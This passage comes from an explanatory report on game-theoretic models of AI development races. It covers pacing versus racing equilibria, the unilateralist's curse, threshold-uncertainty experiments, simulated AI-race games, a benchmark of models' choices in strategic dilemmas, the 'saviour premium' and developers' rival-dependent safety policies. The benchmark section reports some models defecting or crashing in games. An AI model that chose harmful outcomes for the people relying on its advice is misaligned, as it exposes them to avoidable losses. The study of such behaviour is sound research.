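When the hazard is low, the extra freedom doesn't make permanent pacing viable. If firms also discount the future so heavily that δ + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), perpetual racing is the only outcome for firms that start level on the line. With α = 0.15, β = 0.05 and a hazard of 0.04, the discount rate would have to be above 21% a year. More patient firms might find some other arrangement.

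Under a higher hazard, firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. This works for a wide range of profit functions. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when, at every point, both firms would earn at least as much from pacing as from racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also give an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is above α, g is above one half and the firms start level on the line.

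Cooperation between the firms is not always safe for everyone else. In part of the middle region, patient firms can earn more by taking turns developing past the safety line than by pacing. Each firm accepts the danger of the other's turn in exchange for its own turn.

### Why the belief pulls two ways

A developer that decides alignment is harder than it thought may change its estimate of λ, g or both. A higher λ favours pacing, but a lower g favours racing because firms that keep to the line must then give up more growth. The examples below use made-up numbers, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05.

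| Hazard λ | Speed of safety research g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Racing |
| 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Pacing |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Racing and pacing |

Suppose both firms start in the first row and then learn that the hazard is 0.07 a year, which gives a race about a 50% chance of ending in disaster within ten years. If nothing else changes, they can now sustain pacing. But if the same news lowers g from 0.5 to 0.2, the hazard needed for pacing rises from 0.05 to 0.08, and both firms would still choose to race.

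Slow safety research can encourage racing only up to a point. Since g cannot be negative, the lower cutoff never exceeds α − β, which is 0.10 here. Firms that believe the hazard is above 0.10 could sustain pacing even if they thought safety research achieved almost nothing, though pacing would then mean barely advancing.

A low g does more harm once firms are above the line. Suppose two firms are tied at one unit above it, with a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 15%. At g = 0.5, safety research would catch up in two years. The firms pause, because pausing is worth more than racing for any wait under about 3.2 years. At g = 0.2, catching up would take five years, but the firms would wait at most 1.3 years, so both race on. Even under the pacing strategy, firms race when safety research is too far behind.

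In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh leave out safety research and assume that a firm adds no more risk once it stops, so believing that the hazard is higher can only make stopping more attractive. The two models differ in whether an existing system remains dangerous while its owner waits.

### How much faster labs race than a common rule would allow

Gan's model, discussed earlier under risk compensation, is a numerical model of a similar race. It covers a takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs keeps its research share constant throughout.

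The danger comes partly from the existence of powerful systems and partly from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
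|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximize the labs' total payoff. This share has to be tiny because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that halves its research share finishes only about four months later. The earlier 4% figure for a common pace applies when every lab also raises its safety share from 5% to 25%.

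The labs go faster than the common rule for two reasons. They are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab also ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals' stakes.

Gan measures these forces by how much cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the takeoff) must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab also reduces its chance at the prize by waiting, a loss equivalent to about 2.5 points, which raises the total to 2.75. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, the required reduction is three times as large, or about 8.3 points.

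The two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share of the extra danger depends on which force Gan removes first.

| Chance of catastrophe when labs race | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |
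| Average share due to the uncounted hazard | 35% | 56% |

Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% on capability research in both columns, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. For labs to race that fast despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest has to be stronger. The difference between the columns is therefore not evidence that greater danger makes labs care more about winning.

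Many of the other inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months, the 75%, and a 40% target for a regime in which the government caps each company's risk all come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of what is at stake for the industry, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead labs to choose the 50% share. With the contest at its original strength, a takeoff of 9 or 12 months would lead them to race at the maximum of 95%.

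A single lab can achieve only part of what the common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. But when the prize is small compared with what the labs would keep anyway, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

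The belief that safety research is useless has a more extreme effect in Gan's model than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so even labs bound by a common rule would not slow down. Gan's labs have no point at which they can wait safely, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can on the line.

### More competitors

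In Gan's model, two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. That chance rises to 75% with three labs and 81% with four or five. An additional lab makes speed more valuable because there is one more rival to take the prize from.

In a model where the industry has a fixed pool of resources, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. As the number of firms grows, firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), amounts to Tan's cancellation effect, but here the number of rivals determines whether firms end up in that position.

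UChicago Harris adds that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals may slow only a little or even speed up. Under both models, a worried developer has a reason to support industry-wide rules while continuing to race.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes them less reckless. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make that player more likely to win, but only the least restricted system determines the chance of catastrophe. With more players, a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins,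 but it still puts everything at risk.

According to Polborn's equilibrium condition, two is the most dangerous number only if the players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If winning is worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five players than with two. If winning is worth twice the loss, the incentive is about 7% stronger with three players than with two, but about 9% weaker with five. (These figures are new calculations from the condition.)

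The models also differ in s, the danger that a second deployment adds to the first. Polborn sets it to zero for an equally restricted system, while Gan adds up the hazards of all the labs. An analyst who expects rival systems to share the same faults therefore has some reason to worry less about a third or fourth competitor. *Racing to Ruin* also offers some hope for larger groups, because its argument that firms will stop once the danger passes a certain level extends to any number of firms, provided that each sees the others stop immediately.

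### Assumptions that could change the answer

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at a speed g that firms cannot raise by spending more or lower by pausing. Both assumptions are questionable. If safety research needs strong models to study, as Amodei's 2023 view suggests, firms that stayed on the line would learn more slowly than the model implies, which would make pacing less attractive. But if firms could raise g by moving staff and computing power to safety during a pause, pacing would be easier to sustain. Gan also holds safety spending constant, because labs in that model gain nothing from serving customers and would otherwise move all the computing power used to serve them into safety.

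In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also see each other's capabilities, and pacing is harder to sustain when they can't. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the common rule's pace if every capability finding were published immediately.

The assumption that firms care only about profit matters most when applying the cutoffs to real developers. In the third row of the table of made-up numbers, the hazard was 0.07, g was 0.2 and both firms preferred racing. Suppose the discount rate was 15% and each firm also expected to lose something besides profit in a disaster, such as its owners' lives. A firm would then prefer pacing together to racing together if it valued that loss at slightly more than one year of its profits at the time of the disaster. At a hazard of 0.04, the extra loss would have to be worth nearly eight years of profits.

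## Allow for uncertainty and differing estimates of the danger

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* agree on the danger, and each knows that the other agrees. Real developers have to estimate it, and their estimates differ. When any one of them can deploy, the most optimistic estimate may matter more than the typical one.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties that can each take an action affecting everyone. The effect is the same whether one party acts or several do. Each party cares only about the common good and acts if it thinks the action would do more good than harm. Even if nobody is biased, their estimates contain random errors. The unilateralist's curse is that the more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one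 overestimates the action's value by enough to take it.

Suppose the true value to the world of deploying an AI system is −1. Each developer estimates this value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer deploys if its estimate is positive, which requires an error above 1 and has a 16% chance of happening. With five developers, the chance that none makes such an error is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one deploys is 58%. With ten developers, it is 82%.

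Believing that alignment is hard still makes a harmful deployment less likely. If new evidence lowered the true value to −2, and everyone's estimate with it, the chance of at least one of the five developers deploying would fall to 11%. But a group needs a stronger deterrent than a single developer does. Five developers facing a true value of about −1.8 are as likely to produce a harmful deployment as one developer facing −1.

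These developers have no selfish motive. Suppose instead that whoever deploys also receives a private gain of 1. Each developer then deploys if its estimate is above −1, which happens half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five deploys is 97%. If alignment were harder and the true value were −2, that chance would be 58%, the same as at −1 without the private gain.

The curse can also prevent a good agreement. If a pause has a true value of 1 but works only when all five developers join, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

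### Ways to correct for the curse

One remedy is for the parties to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be slow, and the information may be dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A party can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. In an auction, the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a careful bidder offers less than its estimate. Similarly, a careful developer would ask what deployment would be worth if every other developer had decided against it, because only then does its own decision change whether anyone deploys. Assuming that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two parties, or above 1 when there are four.

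With four developers and a true value of −1, raising the bar from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of a harmful deployment from 50% to 9%. If deployment would be good, with a true value of 1, at least one of the four would still clear the higher bar and deploy 94% of the time.

The third remedy is to let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person. A majority vote is better because it is less sensitive to one person's error. The table gives the chance of a harmful deployment with five developers and a true value of −1. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers' errors. (Most of these figures are new calculations.)

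| How the developers decide | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 58% | 41% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 10% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because developers that make the same mistakes are less likely to include one unusual optimist. But they also make voting and sharing estimates less useful. AI companies read the same research and use similar safety tests, so a flaw in those tests could mislead all of them.

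Self-interest is a bigger problem for these remedies. In the original example, all four of a developer's rivals hold back only half the time. If a second deployment adds no danger, a selfish developer would count only half the harm from its own deployment but all of the prize. The shared loss counted in proportion to q in the extension of Tan's model for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much historical progress came from people who acted alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that if people used to defer too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse may have helped offset that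 deference, but this would not make it harmless today.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour optimists, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This could easily happen with AI, since someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible has little reason to found a company that builds frontier models.

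### How small disagreements can undo restraint

Differing estimates also matter when each developer responds to what it expects the others to do. In a global game, each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, the players are forced into the risk-dominant equilibrium as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero. Risk dominance assumes that the rival is equally likely to take either action. This assumption was only a convention until global games provided a reason for it.

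In one earlier version of the build-or-pause game, a misaligned losing system gets the chance to cause a catastrophe half the time. With W and L at 1 and D at 9, mutual pausing is an equilibrium in that version when p is above 10%. When p is above 22%, pausing is best whatever the rival does. If both players knew that p was 12%, and each knew that the other knew, they could both pause.

Now suppose that each player has only a private estimate of p, accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point. A player whose estimate is below 10% builds. A player whose estimate is just above 10% thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, so there is a substantial chance that the rival will build. Pausing at this level makes sense only if the rival is almost certain to pause, so the player builds too. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to build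 at a slightly higher estimate. The same reasoning applies at successively higher estimates, up to about 13%, where a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough to make pausing worthwhile.

The same argument works downwards from 22%, where a player pauses whatever its rival does. A player just below that level thinks its rival will quite likely pause, so it pauses too, and this reasoning continues down to 13%. Two rivals that both put p at 12% will therefore race, even though each is almost sure that the other also sees enough danger to make a joint pause stable. At 15%, the private estimates instead eliminate the equilibrium in which both build.

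The result in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) requires that each action be best in some possible state of the world, whatever the other players do. Whether a race meets this condition depends on s, the danger that a second deployment adds. The table uses the same payoffs, and its third column is a new calculation.

| How often a misaligned losing system causes a catastrophe | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium above | Players with private estimates pause above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
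|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | No guaranteed level | No level below 100% |
| Half the time | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Always | 10% | 10.5% | 11% |

In the first row, players with private estimates build whenever p is below about 18%. Above that they might pause, but nothing rules out the equilibrium in which both build, because no level of danger would make a player pause regardless of what its rival does. An analyst should therefore ask whether, at some level of danger, a developer would prefer losing the race to adding a second dangerous system, and whether the developers consider that level possible. If everybody is certain that p is below 22%, the downward argument in the second row cannot start.

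Private estimates have these effects only if the players have little information in common. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, discuss the criticism that public information, such as market prices, can bring back multiple equilibria. A danger estimate that every developer trusted, and knew the others trusted, might let rivals coordinate on pausing at 12%, but also on racing.

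Developers may still fail to cooperate even if they tell each other their private estimates of the danger. Morris and Shin explain that honest reporting can solve this problem if a player that refuses to cooperate gains nothing from the other's cooperation. But a developer that builds gains if its rival pauses, because it no longer has to share the chance of winning. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and its rival has a reason not to believe it.

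### What people do when everyone could lose

Experiments with real money can show whether a greater shared danger makes people more careful. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran one in which groups of six tried to avert simulated climate change. Each person started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost everything with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

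Members who split the target equally would each contribute €20 and keep €20. In a group that contributed nothing, they would keep €36 on average at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%, so only the 90% risk made the target clearly worth reaching. Even then, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated that treatment. As in a stag hunt, a high p made cooperation worthwhile but did not guarantee it.

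In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested two kinds of uncertainty on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

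When the students knew both the number of chips needed and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, every group suffered the loss, whether or not its size was also uncertain. The students proposed higher targets under this uncertainty, about 167 chips on average, but then bought fewer than half that many.

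The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose everyone else buys 15 chips and the target is exactly 150. A student who buys 14 saves €0.95 after allowing for the lost payment but triggers the €15 loss. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is aiming for 200, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That costs the student €0.15 on average, so each student would rather buy fewer chips, though the group does best by buying all 200.

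By this reasoning, cooperation should be possible if the range of possible targets is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with five ranges and ten groups for each.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
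|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

At 145 to 155, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed between this range and the next one, as the theory predicted. (The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 study, so the two papers probably share those groups.)

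Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and that uncertainty about it generally did harm. The evidence on whether unknown odds are worse than known ones is mixed, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024). Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there isn't one.

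### From students to firms and states

For AI, the uncertain loss is D, and the uncertain target is how much precaution is enough. Developers might agree that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe and still each take one more small step, because nobody knows which step would cause it. The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids this problem because both firms know where the safety line is. If real developers don't, tests that locate the line more precisely may encourage more restraint than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be.

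However, a very large loss could offset uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, students could have sustained cooperation even with a threshold range of 100 to 200. A developer that expects a catastrophe to kill everyone may therefore be more careful than the students were. Having fewer competitors would not help in the same way, because the 15.8 figure does not depend on the number of players.

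The students also had no prize for coming first, so their task was easier than a developer's. In their game, one person could make up for another by buying extra chips. But if the danger depends only on the most advanced system, as in *Racing to Ruin*, other firms' caution cannot compensate for a reckless leading firm.

In other respects, firms and states have advantages, since they can negotiate for months, hire experts and inspect one another's work. Discussion alone may help somewhat. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that discussion improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on people determined to contribute nothing. But in a race with only a few large competitors, even one that is determined not to cooperate may be enough to make cooperation fail.

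### People in simulated AI races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired up 338 people who played rival companies. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

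The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. This is surprising because the incentives were different. Against a rival who always played safe, a player who never did would expect about 49 points at 60% and 12 at 90%, while a player who also always played safe would expect 59. These figures are new calculations for an average race of nine rounds. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

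The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that q matters more than p, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. It also doesn't prove that one move caused the next. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment shows how people respond to a private danger in a race but doesn't test whether they discount a danger that a rival could impose on them anyway.

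War games come closer to the real situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI becomes far more powerful. The companies usually raced, even though the game is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. They tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.

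Teams that agreed to slow down struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Companies usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for example by nationalizing them. In the races, players often split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying. Good outcomes almost always required coordination.

These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games. No comparison group was told that AI was safe, so the sessions can't show whether fear of AI made players more or less willing to race. The games do suggest that knowing about the danger is not enough to stop a race. Players may be more reckless than real leaders because nobody dies in a game, but real leaders also face pressure from investors and voters that a short exercise can't reproduce.

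### What AI models choose

Leaders may increasingly ask AI models for strategic advice or let them negotiate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts.

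| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

The model a government consults could therefore affect the advice it gets as much as the type of game does. Gemini 3 Flash seems to respond to the incentives, since it mostly defects when defection is dominant and cooperates when cooperation can be stable. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperates even when a selfish player would not. This benefits both sides if the rival also cooperates, but otherwise leaves its user exposed. Google and Anthropic have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

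The models' choices also depended on how the games were described. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models choose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When Cobben and colleagues gave them only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who asks a model to analyse an AI race as a payoff table may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what could go wrong.

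In tests on six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Promises sometimes made outcomes worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The models crashed in 6% of these games without promises, 26% when they could exchange messages beforehand, and 38% with contracts. Crashes rose because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

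## Compare each developer's safety with its rival's

In nearly all the models so far, rivals' systems are equally dangerous, but developers seldom believe this about their own. A developer can expect any powerful AI system to be hard to control and still want to deploy first, because it thinks its rival's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than its own. Its choice then depends on g, the gap between the probability that its rival's system causes a catastrophe and the probability that its own does.

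### The saviour premium

In Tan's basic model, the expected loss from catastrophe cancels because it is the same whichever player deploys. Tan then considers a player that thinks its own system is safer. Suppose developer A puts its own catastrophe probability at p and B's at p + g. If second place is worth nothing, A expects

(1 − p)V − pD − I

from going first and −(p + g)D from letting B go first. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives

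(1 − p)V − I + gD

Tan calls the last term, gD, the "saviour premium". It is the loss that A expects to avoid by keeping B from deploying.

Suppose D is 20, the entry cost is 1, and A puts its own p at 10% and B's at 20%. The premium is 20 × 0.1, or 2, which is more than the entry cost. A therefore deploys even with no prize, because it expects −3 from going first and −4 from following.

| A's own p | B's p, as A sees it | Saviour premium | Smallest prize for which A preempts |
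|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | None needed |
| 20% | 10% | −2 | 3.75 |

For a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival, however, a larger catastrophe D is a reason to deploy. With D at 200, a gap of half a percentage point would cover the entry cost. Tan concludes that the developers with the most reason to hurry are those that fear a catastrophe most and trust their rivals' safeguards least. Both conditions are necessary. A developer that greatly fears misaligned AI but thinks its rival is just as careful gets no premium.

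Tan suggests that the gap could also be real, if one developer spends more on safety research than the other. A safety breakthrough that only one developer has would then give it a reason to deploy sooner. If both systems had a p of 20%, A would preempt only for a prize above 1.25. If A then cut its own p to 10%, it would preempt even without a prize.

### When both developers think they are the safer one

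Suppose A and B each put their own p at 10% and the other's at 20%. At least one of them must be wrong, but both have a reason to deploy immediately. If the true figure is 15% for both systems, each developer thinks deploying first makes it better off by 1, when it really makes it worse off by 1.

If the developers agree about which of them is safer, they have much less reason to rush. Suppose both accept that A's p is 10% and B's is 20%. B would then rather follow than lead unless the prize is above 3.75. A can work this out, so it can wait until the prize reaches A's break-even value of 3.33. The average danger is the same as in the first case, so the harm in that case comes from the disagreement.

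Even a developer that really is safer needs three other things to be true before the premium justifies deploying.

Deploying first makes sense for a developer only if its rival is likely to deploy when the developer waits. In the example with no prize, A should deploy only if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that B would hold back.

Deploying first reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it also stops B from deploying. If B deploys anyway and the two systems fail independently, A's deployment raises the risk from 20% with B's system alone to 28% with both.

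Finally, rushing to deploy first can shrink the safety gap that justifies entering the race. If A can beat B only by skipping tests, and this raises A's p from 10% to 18%, the premium drops from 2 to 0.4 and no longer covers the entry cost.

### What "hard for everyone" does to the gap

Tan doesn't say how the gap changes when alignment becomes harder for both developers. The following example is new and depends on an assumption about what it means to be better at alignment.

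A system's odds of being safe are the chance that it is safe divided by the chance that it isn't, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. Suppose A's log-odds are always 0.5 higher than B's, which makes A's odds about 1.65 times B's. If B's system has a 50% chance of being safe, B's odds are 1 and A's are 1.65, so A's system has a 1.65/2.65, or 62%, chance of being safe. The last two columns of the table again use a D of 20 and an entry cost of 1.

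| Chance that B's system is safe | Chance that A's system is safe | Gap in percentage points | Saviour premium | Smallest prize for which A preempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 1.4 | None needed |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 2.4 | None needed |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 | 1.8 | None needed |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.05 |

The safety motive for deploying first is strongest when alignment is moderately hard, because B will probably also succeed if alignment is easy, and A will probably also fail if it is nearly hopeless. On the difficulty scale that Hubinger borrowed from Olah, the motive would be strongest somewhere around the Apollo programme. Evidence that alignment is harder than expected could therefore speed up a developer that had thought it fairly easy, but slow down one that already thought it very hard.

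How quickly the motive fades depends on D. With D at 20, the premium covers the entry cost when B's system has between about a 9% and an 86% chance of being safe. With D at 200, the range is about 1% to 99%. A developer that expects a catastrophe to kill everyone would have to consider alignment almost completely hopeless before it lost this motive.

The pattern would change if A's chance of failure were always two-thirds of B's. The gap would then keep growing, from about 2 percentage points when B's chance of failure is 5% to 32 points when it is 95%. This assumption about skill might be right if A had a test that caught a third of dangerous systems and A never deployed a system that failed it. It seems less plausible if both developers have to solve a problem that neither understands.

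### "Better us than them" as a reason to start a company

This reasoning predates the current race. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men co-founded in December 2015. By September 2017, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, was worried about Musk, writing that a proposed new structure for OpenAI could give Musk absolute control over AGI.

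People who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly founded new ones. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI. Tan cites xAI's stated goal of building a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a response to the perceived failings of OpenAI and Google. In Gan's model, each additional lab up to the fourth makes a catastrophe more likely, so a founder would need a considerable safety advantage just to offset the risk added by joining the race.

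In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that AI's risks led him to ask whether he should work in the field at all. Part of his reason for doing so was that the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He argues that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is mainly an argument for staying near the frontier, where a company can study strong models and influence other developers. It doesn't require Anthropic to deploy first, so it is weaker than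 the claim behind the saviour premium.

Tan treats statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of developers believing they are safer than their rivals. But as Tan describes it, Altman argues that a democratic AGI led by the United States is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. That argument is about who should control a working system, so it concerns L, the loss from coming second, and would apply even if both systems were equally safe.

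### Two different arguments about China

American arguments for beating China often claim both that China would be less careful, which concerns g, and that it would misuse a system it could control, which concerns L. The strongest forms of these claims are difficult to hold together, because a rival can dominate the world only if its system works.

If losing to a safe rival means a loss of L, A's reason to go first grows by L multiplied by the chance that B's system is safe. With L at 5, this adds 4 if B's system has an 80% chance of being safe, but only 1 if it has a 20% chance. An official who says that a Chinese superintelligence would almost certainly escape control therefore can't also count most of the loss from Chinese domination as a reason to go first.

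One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether the official would let China go first if it used the same safety methods as the best American company. An official who says no is mainly worried about L, and more evidence about Chinese safety practices would probably not change their mind.

Racing for this reason could also remove the safety gap. Chinese regulators have named loss of control as a danger, as described earlier, so Chinese developers may care about it too. Tan reports that some strategists describe rigorous safety testing as a burden that the United States cannot bear in its race with China. If American developers acted on that view, they could lose the safety advantage that was supposed to justify the race.

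### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers have written comparisons with their rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. But when it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

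OpenAI set four conditions for such a change. It would have to first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. In its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the earlier document.

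Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version of the new policy as current.

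The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
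- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

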